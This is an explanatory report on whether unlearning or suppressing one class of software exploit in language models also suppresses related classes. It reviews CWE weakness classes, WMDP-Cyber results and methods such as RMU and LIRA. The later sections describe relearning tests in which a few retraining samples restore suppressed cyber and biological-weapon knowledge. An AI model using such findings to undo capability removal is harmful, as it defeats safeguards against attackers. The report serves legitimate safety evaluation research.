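# Whether suppressing one class of software exploit in an AI model also suppresses related classes

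## What is an exploit class, and what would count as transfer?

Large language models can find security flaws in software, and the strongest can also write attacks that exploit them. The same models write and repair a lot of ordinary code, so developers would like to remove the dangerous skills without harming the useful ones. One approach is to make a model worse at a single kind of attack while trying to leave its other skills unchanged. But training aimed at one skill can change others, an effect that researchers call transfer. A model that gets worse at one kind of attack might therefore get worse at similar kinds too, or stay just as good at them, or lose some of its ability to program.

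A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit uses the flaw to produce an actual effect, such as running unauthorised code. CSTA's *Exploit*, a glossary entry from an association of computer science teachers, counts programs, data and sequences of commands as exploits. Most vulnerabilities come from mistakes that programmers have made many times before, and MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public list of these mistakes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The October 2026 edition holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

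A weakness class is a kind of vulnerability with a common cause, as numbered in that list, and an exploit class is the set of exploits that use one weakness class. MITRE uses the word "class" more narrowly, for the second of four levels of abstraction in its list. *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (MITRE, 2025) gives the levels, from most general to most specific, as pillar, class, base and variant. Most of the kinds of flaw that programmers know by name, including the three described next, are at the base level.

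### Three weaknesses and two families

An out-of-bounds write happens when a program writes data outside a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory. It is like a clerk copying a long surname into a row of boxes on a paper form, running past the last box and writing over the next answer. The neighbouring memory may hold data that determines which instruction runs next, so the harms listed in MITRE's *CWE-787* range from a crash to an attacker changing that data and running their own code. The flaw is common in C and C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer.

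Now suppose someone asks the clerk to read back fifty letters of an entry that has only ten, and the clerk reads on into the next person's record. This is an out-of-bounds read. It changes nothing on the form, but it reveals what was in the neighbouring boxes. The best-known case in MITRE's *CWE-125* is Heartbleed, a bug in which the software accepted a stated length that did not match the data and sent back memory that could include private cryptographic keys.

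SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, as MITRE's *CWE-89* describes it, a program builds a database command partly from a user's input without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL, so the database treats part of the input as commands. For example, someone can enter an instruction in a surname field, and the database will carry it out. The usual fix is to send the command and the data separately. Checking the input's length, the main fix for the two buffer flaws, does not address the problem because SQL injection involves no overrun.

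MITRE places the out-of-bounds write and the out-of-bounds read under one parent, the failure to keep operations within the bounds of a memory buffer. The newest edition of its catalogue also labels the main aspects of each weakness. The out-of-bounds read is labelled "read", "memory buffer" and "out-of-bounds", and changing "read" to "write" would fairly describe the out-of-bounds write. SQL injection is in a different branch, which covers failures to neutralise special characters before another component interprets them. The two buffer flaws therefore belong to the memory-safety family, and SQL injection belongs to the injection family.

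Exploit classes overlap more than their numbering suggests. One vulnerability can involve several classes in sequence, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls a chain. In its example, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large to store and wraps round to a small number, so the program writes past the end of a buffer that is too short. An exploit for that flaw belongs to two classes at once. Some classes also contain others. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, the out-of-bounds write ranks fifth, and three of its subtypes are listed separately at eleventh, fourteenth and sixteenth. An experimenter who trained a model on one of these and tested it on another could report transfer between classes even though the two differ in little more than where the buffer is in memory.

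In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) trained models to write safer code and wanted to test them on weaknesses unrelated to those used in training. They found the CWE entries so entangled that they sorted them by hand into an injection group of 27 and a memory-safety group of 15. They then dropped any training problem that also carried a label from the group held back for testing. This step makes the design a test of transfer, because otherwise a change in the held-back group could come directly from the training data. However, the test depends on the accuracy of the labels, which a language model assigned, and some of the sorting is debatable. For example, infinite loops are in the memory-safety group, while format-string flaws, which can corrupt memory, are in the injection group.

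### What a developer can suppress

The skill of exploiting buffer overflows has several parts that a developer might target separately. The most basic is factual knowledge, such as what an out-of-bounds write is, which languages allow it, and what protections exist. Researchers usually test this knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The best-known set, WMDP, covers biology, chemistry and cyber security.

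Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working exploit. A model can be good at the first and poor at the second. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser for flaws, its developer, Anthropic, found that the model turned its findings into exploits in only two cases, and those worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. A month later, Anthropic described a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was good at both. Engineers with no formal security training used it to obtain complete working exploits overnight, while Opus 4.6 had scored close to zero on the company's internal tests of unaided exploit development. But a developer might not be able to remove exploit development from the stronger model without also weakening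 discovery, because a skill that appears later may still depend on the same underlying abilities.

Another possible target is a model's habit of writing vulnerable code when people ask for ordinary programs. The model isn't attacking anyone in this case. Wang and colleagues asked QwQ 32B, an openly available reasoning model, for a function that greets a user on a web page. The code worked but allowed an attacker to plant a script in the page. When they told the model to write securely, it trimmed spaces from the user's name, which does nothing against that flaw. A model can also have this habit even when it knows how to write secure code. Wang and colleagues observe that reasoning models in general produce vulnerable code about as often as other models, although reasoning models can often avoid the flaws when instructed to.

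The last of the five is willingness to help. A model may fully understand a weakness and be able to exploit it, but decline to do so.

Developers have four main ways to intervene. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge or skills through further training or a change to the model's internal activity. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without trying to remove the skill. Developers can also leave material out of training so the model never learns from it. Outside classifiers are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them, without changing the model.

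All four can produce suppression, meaning that the model, or the service built on it, shows a skill less. Only some could produce removal, meaning that the model would have to learn the skill again. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers use "unlearning" for nearly all of these methods and then judge success by whether the model fails to give the right answer. A model that refuses every question about buffers does as badly on such a test as one that knows nothing about them. They would reserve the term for cases where the altered model is practically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set, the material the model is meant to lose. Most work on dangerous skills does not meet that standard or try to, and the wider sense is now the usual one. But the distinction matters for transfer, because a falling score on a second weakness class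 does not by itself show whether the model has become more cautious, because refusals spread, or less able, because ignorance did.

### Near and far

Whether suppression "reaches related skills" depends on how the skills are related. They may involve weakness classes in the same family, such as out-of-bounds writes and out-of-bounds reads, or in different families, such as either of those and SQL injection. They may also involve the same weakness class at different stages of an attack: finding an out-of-bounds write, building an exploit for it, and joining that exploit to others. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, cite the joining of partial exploits into a complete attack as part of what worried them about Mythos Preview. Further stages include choosing targets, delivering the exploit and escaping detection. Anthropic lists all three in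 a study of exploits for flaws that already have a published fix, where the fix points to the flaw and removes much of the work of discovery. Across 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself.

Whole domains, such as cyber security and biology, are the furthest apart. If a model does worse on biology after training aimed at computer attacks, it has probably been damaged in general or has learned to avoid anything that looks hazardous. A developer would learn little from either result about how exploit classes relate to one another.

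MITRE's tree groups flaws by cause, but they could also be grouped by effect or by how attackers use them. An out-of-bounds write and an SQL injection are close in effect, since either may let an attacker run commands on the machine. Out-of-bounds reads and writes are siblings in the tree, but they can also be used together. MITRE notes that an out-of-bounds read can reveal memory addresses, which make it easier to exploit a separate weakness reliably. A forget set made of realistic attacks on out-of-bounds writes could therefore contain many out-of-bounds reads. If the model then became worse at exploiting reads, that would be a direct result of the training, not evidence of transfer. A language model may also group flaws differently from MITRE.

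### Too little spread and too much

If suppressing one class of exploit doesn't suppress others, an attacker can switch classes. Attackers rarely care which mistake lets them in, so a model that can no longer exploit out-of-bounds writes but has kept its other skills may still give them what they need. MITRE's 2025 ranking counts, for each of its 25 classes, the vulnerabilities that also appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in real attacks. The counts total 123. The largest is 20, for operating-system command injection, so perfectly suppressing that class alone would leave 103. Nine of the 25 classes, with 61 of these vulnerabilities, belong to the injection group that Wang and colleagues drew up, so even suppression that spread across that whole group but no further would leave about half.

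These counts are a rough guide to which flaws attackers use, not to what a model can do, and they make switching look easier than it often is. An attacker can only exploit flaws that the target has. Programs in languages that manage their own memory, such as Java, are largely free of buffer overflows, and a program with no database has no SQL injection flaws. If a system's flaws belong to the suppressed class, the model is less help to someone set on attacking that system, though someone looking for any victim can move on to another. The argument from switching is therefore strongest for indiscriminate crime and weaker for an attack on a chosen target, where suppressing one class might at least slow the attacker.

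Suppression that spreads to legitimate programming skills harms defenders and ordinary programmers. Anyone who writes in C handles buffer lengths constantly. MITRE's advice for preventing out-of-bounds writes is largely to check sizes and boundaries, and attackers look for errors in those same sizes and boundaries. Attackers and maintainers also both use fuzzing, one of the most effective ways to detect out-of-bounds reads, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and monitors it for crashes. A model that had lost all ability to work with buffers would be safer in the wrong hands, but it would be poor at helping the people who have to fix the code.

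A developer probably wants suppression of exploit development to transfer across weakness classes, because otherwise an attacker can switch to another class. But it should not transfer to the stages of discovery and repair, which defenders need. A training method is not guaranteed to produce the first kind of transfer without the second.

How far suppression should spread is partly a matter of definition. Under Yoon and colleagues' strict standard, if training without the forget set would have left a model worse at out-of-bounds reads, then a properly unlearned model should be worse at them too, even if that ability is useful. They accept this consequence and note that many forget sets are entangled with abilities people want to keep. Safety work usually follows a policy instead, so someone has to decide what the policy covers. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to make a model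 forget bomb-making, which might cover only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. This decision looks harder for software exploits, because the dangerous skill and the everyday one often concern the same few lines of code.

### Measuring the loss

Comparing losses across skills takes some care, because the scores start from different places and guessing earns marks. On a four-choice test a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, the chance level. Only the part of a score above that level reflects skill, so a sensible measure is the share of it that disappears:

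loss = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − chance level)

The numbers in the table are invented. They illustrate a hypothetical case in which a developer suppresses a model's knowledge of out-of-bounds writes, then tests the model on both out-of-bounds writes and out-of-bounds reads.

| Invented example | Before | After | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
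| Target: out-of-bounds writes | 65% | 35% | 30 | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Neighbour: out-of-bounds reads | 60% | 50% | 10 | 10 ÷ 35 = about 29% |

Without the correction, the target would seem to have lost 46% of its score and the neighbour 17%. The correction shows that the target lost most of what the test could detect and that the neighbour's loss was also substantial.

To tell whether the neighbour's 29% loss is transfer between related skills, we also need the model's score on an unrelated subject, which the table doesn't include. Suppose the developer had tested one, and the score fell from 70% to 57%. That loss would be 13 ÷ 45, again about 29%, and the most likely explanation for both falls would be that the training had damaged the model generally. If the unrelated score had fallen only from 70% to 69%, a loss of about 2%, the evidence for an effect specific to memory-safety flaws would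 be much stronger. Experimenters therefore need to test a distant skill as well as a near one. The retain set, the material on which the model must stay as good as before, partly serves this purpose, but a model may do as well as before on the material it was trained to retain and still get worse elsewhere.

The measure becomes unreliable when a skill starts close to chance. A model that starts at 30% and drops two points has nominally lost 40% of its above-chance score, but two points is well within the noise of most tests. Even the neighbour's ten-point drop is not certain to be real. If each test had 200 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the drop would be roughly twice the standard error of the difference, or somewhat more if the model answered the same questions both times.

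Scores can also fall below chance, which makes the loss exceed 100%. This usually means the model is refusing, answering in a form the test does not accept, or avoiding answers it can still identify as correct. Any of these weakens a claim that the capability was removed. On tests that require a working exploit, guessing earns almost nothing, so chance is close to zero and the formula becomes an ordinary percentage fall.

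## What have unlearning experiments removed from models' cyber knowledge?

Researchers usually use WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security part of the WMDP quiz, to test whether a model has forgotten cyber knowledge. Each question has four choices, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released the test in *The WMDP Benchmark* along with their own unlearning method, and researchers still compare the results of newer methods with theirs.

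### A quiz sorted by stage of attack

Li and colleagues sort 2,225 cyber questions by stage of attack. Nearly two-thirds (1,455) fall under "weaponization and vulnerability discovery", where the model has to read assembly or source code, analyze network traffic, or know what various security tools do. Another 272 concern exploitation, by which they mean launching an existing exploit. The rest cover scouting a target, what an intruder does after breaking in, and general background. Vulnerability discovery and exploit development therefore share a category, so a drop in the total score cannot show which of the two a model lost.

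Cyber security is a single target, and none of the headings in the published breakdown is a weakness class. Questions about out-of-bounds writes and SQL injection would count equally towards the same total, and the breakdown gives no way to separate them.

The training texts are just as broad. Li and colleagues gathered their forget set from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by searching for terms such as "fuzzing", "binary exploitation", "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". They then had a language model rate each passage for practical attacking detail and kept only the highest-rated ones. For the retain set they searched for terms such as "data structures", "databases", "operating systems" and "web development". None of the terms in either list names a weakness class. "Binary exploitation", which means attacking compiled programs, comes closest, because such attacks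 mostly exploit memory-safety flaws. The forget list has no obvious equivalent for injection flaws, and the retain list includes databases and web development, where SQL injection usually occurs. An experimenter who uses this material may therefore unintentionally suppress one weakness family more directly than another.

The quiz also rests on the assumption that unlearning carries over to related, more dangerous knowledge. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, lies close to it or forms part of it. They reason, for instance, that a model that loses knowledge of a cyberweapon's components becomes less useful for building the weapon. They tested the assumption for biology, using 122 questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions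 as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that unlearning extended to related and more dangerous facts in biology, but they ran no such check for cyber security.

### How the training works

Researchers usually combine forgetting and retaining in a single quantity, which training then makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = λ_forget × L_forget(θ) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

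Here θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and L(θ) is the total loss. The forget loss, L_forget(θ), is high while the model still handles the forget set as it originally did, and falls as that behaviour stops. The retain loss, L_retain(θ), rises as the model drifts from its original behaviour on the retain set. The two λs are fixed positive numbers that set how much each loss counts. A larger λ_forget makes the model forget more thoroughly but puts its other abilities at greater risk.

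Neither term covers material outside the two sets. If the forget set contained only attacks on out-of-bounds writes, and the retain set only general prose, the formula would neither reward nor penalise a change in the model's skill at exploiting out-of-bounds reads. That skill might fall or survive, depending on how much the two skills share inside the model and how precisely the method targets what it removes.

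Li and colleagues' own method changes the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They first called it CUT, and a later version is known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. The experimenter keeps a frozen copy of the original model and feeds the same forget passage to the frozen copy and the copy in training. The forget loss is the squared distance, at one chosen layer, between the trained copy's activity and a deliberately wrong target, so training moves the activity towards that target. For retain passages, the target is the frozen copy's activity, which keeps the trained copy's activity close to the original's. When the altered model reads about hacking, the layers after the chosen one receive numbers that no longer represent what they used to, so they cannot produce a sensible answer.

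In CUT, the wrong target was meant to resemble ignorance. Li and colleagues compared the model's activity when they described it as a novice at some topic with its activity when they described it as an expert, and pushed it in the novice's direction. RMU instead pushes the activity in a random direction, as *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) explains. That this works nearly as well suggests that most of the effect comes from scrambling the activity and little from imitating a novice. When Easley and Farquhar applied RMU to another model, its answers often broke down into nonsense, such as the word "of" over and over. A model that had never read about hacking would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

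Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text instead of their GitHub retain set in the main experiments, because CUT did better when the retain material was clearly different from the forget material. The training was therefore meant to protect encyclopaedia prose and included no retain material on programming. The model lost introductory knowledge of computer security along with the knowledge CUT was meant to remove.

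*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method sorts the forget documents into clusters by topic and records the model's average internal activity on each cluster. When a question arrives, a small separate language model measures how close the question's topic is to each cluster. If no cluster is close enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the system takes the direction associated with the matching clusters, removes whatever it shares with the retain set, and turns the model's activity away from what remains. The activity keeps its overall size, which helps the later layers continue to produce coherent text.

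Turani and colleagues call the system GUARD-IT and tested most of its parts on a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. The gate, which decides whether the system acts, responded to 86% of the questions it was supposed to catch and to 1% of unrelated ones. In another test, they kept the gate but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse. This version scored 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more forgetting, because the model still assigned high probability to the correct answers. GUARD-IT scored 0.68.

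GUARD-IT suppresses the knowledge but, as Turani and colleagues acknowledge, leaves it in the weights. Its effect also depends on which questions the small language model treats as similar. If targeting one weakness class also affected a second, the cause might be that questions about the two read alike, and the result would be little evidence of how the main model organises its skills.

### Results on the quiz

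Turani and colleagues ran GUARD-IT on Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, and compared their result with the scores Li and colleagues had published for other methods. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam that researchers use to check general knowledge. It also has four answer choices per question, so the same correction for guessing applies to both tests. LLMU trains a model to do worse on the forget set, SCRUB trains it to diverge from a frozen copy on that set, and SSD weakens the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

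| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Cyber | Share of above-chance score lost | MMLU | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.10% | – | 58.90% | – |
| LLMU | 39.50% | 20% | 44.70% | 42% |
| SCRUB | 39.30% | 21% | 51.20% | 23% |
| SSD | 35.00% | 45% | 40.70% | 54% |
| RMU | 28.20% | 82% | 57.50% | 4% |
| GUARD-IT | 26.47% | 92% | 58.05% | 3% |

For GUARD-IT, the calculation is (43.10 − 26.47) ÷ (43.10 − 25), or about 92%. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD all removed a larger share of the model's general knowledge than of its cyber knowledge, so they barely count as targeted. RMU and GUARD-IT removed a much larger share of its cyber knowledge than of its general knowledge.

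The ranking of the best two methods, RMU and GUARD-IT, is less certain. With about 2,200 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so the 1.7-point gap between them could easily be luck. GUARD-IT's 26.47% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Zephyr originally scored only 18 points above chance, and even GPT-4, which Li and colleagues tested for comparison, scored 51.8%.

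CUT lowered Zephyr's quiz score from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is about chance. If a tenth of the questions had kept the original average while the others fell to chance, the score would have been nearly 27%. So no large block of the quiz is likely to have escaped, whatever mixture of weakness classes it contains, unless other blocks fell well below chance and masked it. The larger Yi-34B fell from 45.8% to 29.2%, losing about 80% of its above-chance score, so more pockets of knowledge could have survived there. The suppression was wide, but so was the forget set, so we cannot tell from this result whether forgetting spread from one weakness class to another or whether the training suppressed each of them directly.

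A method that removed only dangerous knowledge should leave a model scoring above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Easley and Farquhar read a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. After ideal unlearning, a model would guess on the other 108 and answer the harmless ones as well as before. Zephyr would then score about 28% if it had known the harmless questions no better than the rest, and higher if it had known them better. The sample is small and the judgements are Easley and Farquhar's own, but the last few points of the drop to 24.9% or 26.47% may well have come from losing ordinary computing knowledge.

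Li and colleagues are cautious about using the quiz in this way. They think unlearning suits biology better, because most cyber knowledge is useful for defence as well as attack. They suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as security professionals.

### When the quiz and the written answers disagree

Easley and Farquhar propose a method called LIRA, which changes how a model interprets a question. They train a classifier to detect, from the model's internal activity, whether a question belongs to the forget set. They then train the model until the classifier's accuracy drops, while a retain loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions stable. They retrain the classifier and repeat both steps. By the end, a question about hacking produces almost the same internal activity as an ordinary computing question.

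The researchers found that the GitHub passages were poor training material. Many were the text of whole web pages, with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. So they had a language model turn the usable parts into questions with written answers. They could then test the model under study on written answers as well as the quiz, and on both benign computing and attacks.

The table shows changes from the original model, with accuracy in percentage points. Loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct written answer, so a rise means the model has got worse. Gradient difference is a simple older method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

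| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | Loss, cyber answers | Loss, benign computing answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | +0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | +0.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | +0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
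| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | +0.0 | +0.0 |

LIRA lowered Gemma's quiz score from 58% to 37%, removing about 64% of its above-chance score. GUARD-IT removed 92%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ and Easley and Farquhar deliberately stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%. They estimate that an ideally unlearned Gemma would score between 30% and 37%, depending on how many of the harmless questions it could answer. RMU's score of about 34% is also in that range, so the quiz alone gives little reason to prefer either LIRA or RMU.

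RMU and LIRA differ clearly on the written answers. If the losses are in the usual units, RMU's rise of 1.7 means that the model typically gives each piece of a correct answer a little under a fifth of its earlier probability, and LIRA's rise of 5.4 means less than a two-hundredth. Neither method measurably harmed the benign computing answers.

After unlearning with gradient difference, Gemma became very bad at writing correct cyber answers, but it chose the right letter on the quiz almost as often as before. The two tests would therefore lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether the unlearning had worked. Easley and Farquhar conclude that a lower quiz score is necessary for successful unlearning but not sufficient, since a model trained to answer "A" to everything would also score at chance.

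### From answering questions to exploiting flaws

If a model's quiz answers and written answers can differ on the same facts, a quiz is a poor guide to whether the model can still find a flaw in a program or build an exploit for it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. That argument is reasonable for an unaltered model but weaker for one altered to lower its score, and they warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning. They add that some hazards may appear only in larger, end-to-end tests.

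Yoon and colleagues offer the useful idea of a derived capability, a competence that a model plausibly owes to the forget set but that extends beyond the examples in it. In their example, a company trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and later has to make it forget them. The model's failure on those same problems would be weak evidence that the unlearning had worked, because the model may have become better at mathematics generally and would then still solve new problems.

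Their examples don't include software exploits, but the idea easily applies to them. A model that has read many accounts of buffer overflows may remember facts about them, such as which protections exist and what they are called. It may also have become good at following a length value from one function to another and noticing where a check is missing. Unlearning could make the facts unavailable but leave much of that skill intact. WMDP-Cyber tests somewhat more than facts, since 790 of its questions involve reading assembly or source code, and Li and colleagues included some very simple exploit-writing tasks. But choosing among four answers is still very different from searching a large program, forming a theory about a flaw, and trying things until one works.

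The ability to follow lengths through code may not come from the forget set, since ordinary programming also teaches it. Under Yoon and colleagues' strict definition, a model that kept its exploit skills for this reason would count as properly unlearned, because a model trained without the forget set would also have them. A developer worried about attacks would not find that reassuring.

Some evidence suggests that CUT did more than stop the models from giving answers. Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They would probably have done better if the models had known the answers and were merely declining to give them. But the probes were tested on quiz questions, and further training brought the scores back.

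Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field up to mid-2026, distinguish three depths of forgetting. A method may stop a model from expressing knowledge, weaken the knowledge in the model's internal activity, or make the model equivalent to one that never saw the material. They consider the third the minimum worthwhile defence for hazardous knowledge, and found that no family of methods they reviewed achieves it. The probe results would put CUT at the second depth, at least for quiz facts.

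None of the experiments with CUT, GUARD-IT or LIRA tested whether an unlearned model could find a flaw in a real program or build a working exploit, though other studies may have. The test would probably have been pointless with these models because they had so little of the skill to lose. Even the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6 could barely develop exploits unaided, so a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 would presumably score zero both before and after unlearning. A meaningful test needs a model that can already write exploits, and the companies that own the strongest of these models do not release the weights.

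Nobody appears to have published the more direct experiment either, which would unlearn a single weakness class and then test the model on others. A limited search of preprints found no example, although one could easily exist under a different description or inside a company. The survey by Shankar and colleagues is consistent with this gap, since it lists attack techniques as one item within hazardous knowledge, next to biological agents and weapons design. Researchers have had little reason to divide the subject more finely while the standard quiz gives a single score for all of it.

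## When suppressed knowledge returns, does related knowledge return with it?

Li and colleagues took a model that had undergone unlearning and trained it further on benign cyber material, and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. Harmless material is unlikely to have taught the model that much about attacks, so most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, where the model could no longer use it. If a developer suppresses several kinds of exploit, someone who later restores one might therefore restore the others without training the model on them.

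### What a relearning test measures

Researchers look for hidden knowledge with a relearning test. They retrain a suppressed model briefly and measure how much of the lost score returns:

recovered share = (score after retraining − score after suppression) ÷ (original score − score after suppression)

Fast recovery during retraining suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. A model that still has the knowledge should need only a little retraining, while a model that never had it must learn it from the retraining material. Slow recovery is consistent with removal but does not prove it, because the retraining may have been too weak.

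The type of training material also affects what a recovered score shows. Target material covers the subject the model was meant to lose, so if training on it restores the score, the model may partly have learned the subject again. Related material covers harmless parts of the same field, such as general computing, and unrelated material might be encyclopaedia articles. Recovery after training on either of these is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because they contain few of the answers.

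Any measure of recovery depends on how hard the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a test that gives every model the same small amount of retraining, so that differences reflect how easily the behaviour returns rather than how much computing the researchers used. This allows a fair ranking of unlearning methods, but stronger retraining would recover more from every model.

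The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also determine the result. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), too low a rate recovered nothing and too high a rate ruined the model. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, mattered even more. Three of the five settings were not valid tests, including one that recovered nothing from any model and another that ruined every model. A researcher who chose the first would conclude that every unlearning method had worked.

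### Facts that return without retraining on them

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs*, retrained an unlearned model on public medical articles, and the model again produced hazardous knowledge about biological weapons. However, the articles themselves may have taught the model some of the relevant biology. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule out this explanation.

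Under a strict definition, unlearning has removed a fact from a model only if the weights afterwards would be the same had the fact been different, apart from random variation in training. For example, a model that learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 would have slightly different weights if the true date were 1949, and unlearning must eliminate that difference. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down the other.

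Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They make a model unlearn a set of facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts don't help with the test facts, above-chance accuracy must come from knowledge that was still in the weights after unlearning.

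They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly to Llama 3 8B. On facts learned in the model's original training, the unlearned model after retraining reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on a four-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, the unlearned model would score 52.8%, which is about 79% as far above chance. Even so, the methods had hidden far more knowledge than they had removed.

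In one version of the test, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of the MMLU exam into ten categories and trained a model to unlearn five of them. Retraining on four of the five restored most of the accuracy on the fifth. The unlearning had probably hidden all five in the same way, so that undoing it for four also undid it for the fifth. Overlap in content is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers chose the categories to have little in common.

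Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers. They then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. The model scored 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the ones it was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised the score on the others to 83%. So even when suppression was selective enough to separate one person's birthday from another's, retraining on some of the suppressed facts could restore the rest. Deeb and Roger caution that they engineered this case and that hiding may work differently in ordinary unlearning.

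These results also weaken some of the earlier evidence that the knowledge had been removed. Li and colleagues' probes found little sign of the right answers in the altered models' internal activity, but knowledge can remain in the weights without showing up there. When Deeb and Roger retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, most of the lost accuracy returned.

The methods worked better on facts that a model learned recently. When Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays in extra training and then unlearned them in the usual way, two of the three methods kept the recovery ratio below 35%. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

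The test works for facts but not for skills. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions and apparent duplicates from WMDP, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions. They explain that it is hard to split a skill such as coding into two parts where practising one doesn't help with the other. Exploit development has the same problem. If a model retrained on out-of-bounds writes became better at exploiting out-of-bounds reads, it might have regained a suppressed skill, or it might have learned something new that applies to both.

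### Cyber texts that restored biology

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the widest gap between what a model was retrained on and what knowledge returned. They studied methods that, like RMU, push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction when it reads forget-set text. Besides RMU's random direction, they tried directions associated with truthful answers, positive sentiment and refusal, mainly to see whether the choice would change the model's behaviour in other ways. It did, and they then checked how well the suppression held up.

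Researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and cyber security together, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then retrained each altered model on five samples from one of the two forget sets. The original model scored 43.3% on the cyber questions and 63.9% on the biology questions. The table gives the scores for the versions that add the chosen direction to the model's activations.

| Direction added | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, after 5 cyber samples | Cyber, after 5 biology samples | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after 5 cyber samples | Biology, after 5 biology samples |
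|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3% | 42.3% | 33.6% | 26.8% | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Truthfulness | 26.2% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 25.3% |
| Sentiment | 25.7% | 25.9% | 25.1% | 26.5% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| Refusal | 27.2% | 27.5% | 26.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% |

In the random-direction version, five cyber samples restored 94% of the lost cyber score and 84% of the lost biology score. Five biology samples restored slightly more of the biology score, but only 46% of the lost cyber score. With so few samples, this difference in how well each set restored the other subject may be partly due to which texts were among the five.

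The other three versions recovered far less. The main exception was the refusal version, whose biology score rose to 44.8% after five biology samples. But Dang and colleagues also built versions that remove a direction from the model's activity instead of adding one, and these recovered strongly whatever the direction, so a meaningful direction doesn't protect a model by itself. When the removed direction was truthfulness, five cyber samples raised the cyber score from 28.9% to 40.6% and the biology score from 39.8% to 63.0%.

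Dang and colleagues also varied the type of material and the number of samples, from five to 1,000. Target and related material from either subject restored knowledge of both subjects, but unrelated Wikipedia text did not.

### Shared knowledge or a shared off-switch?

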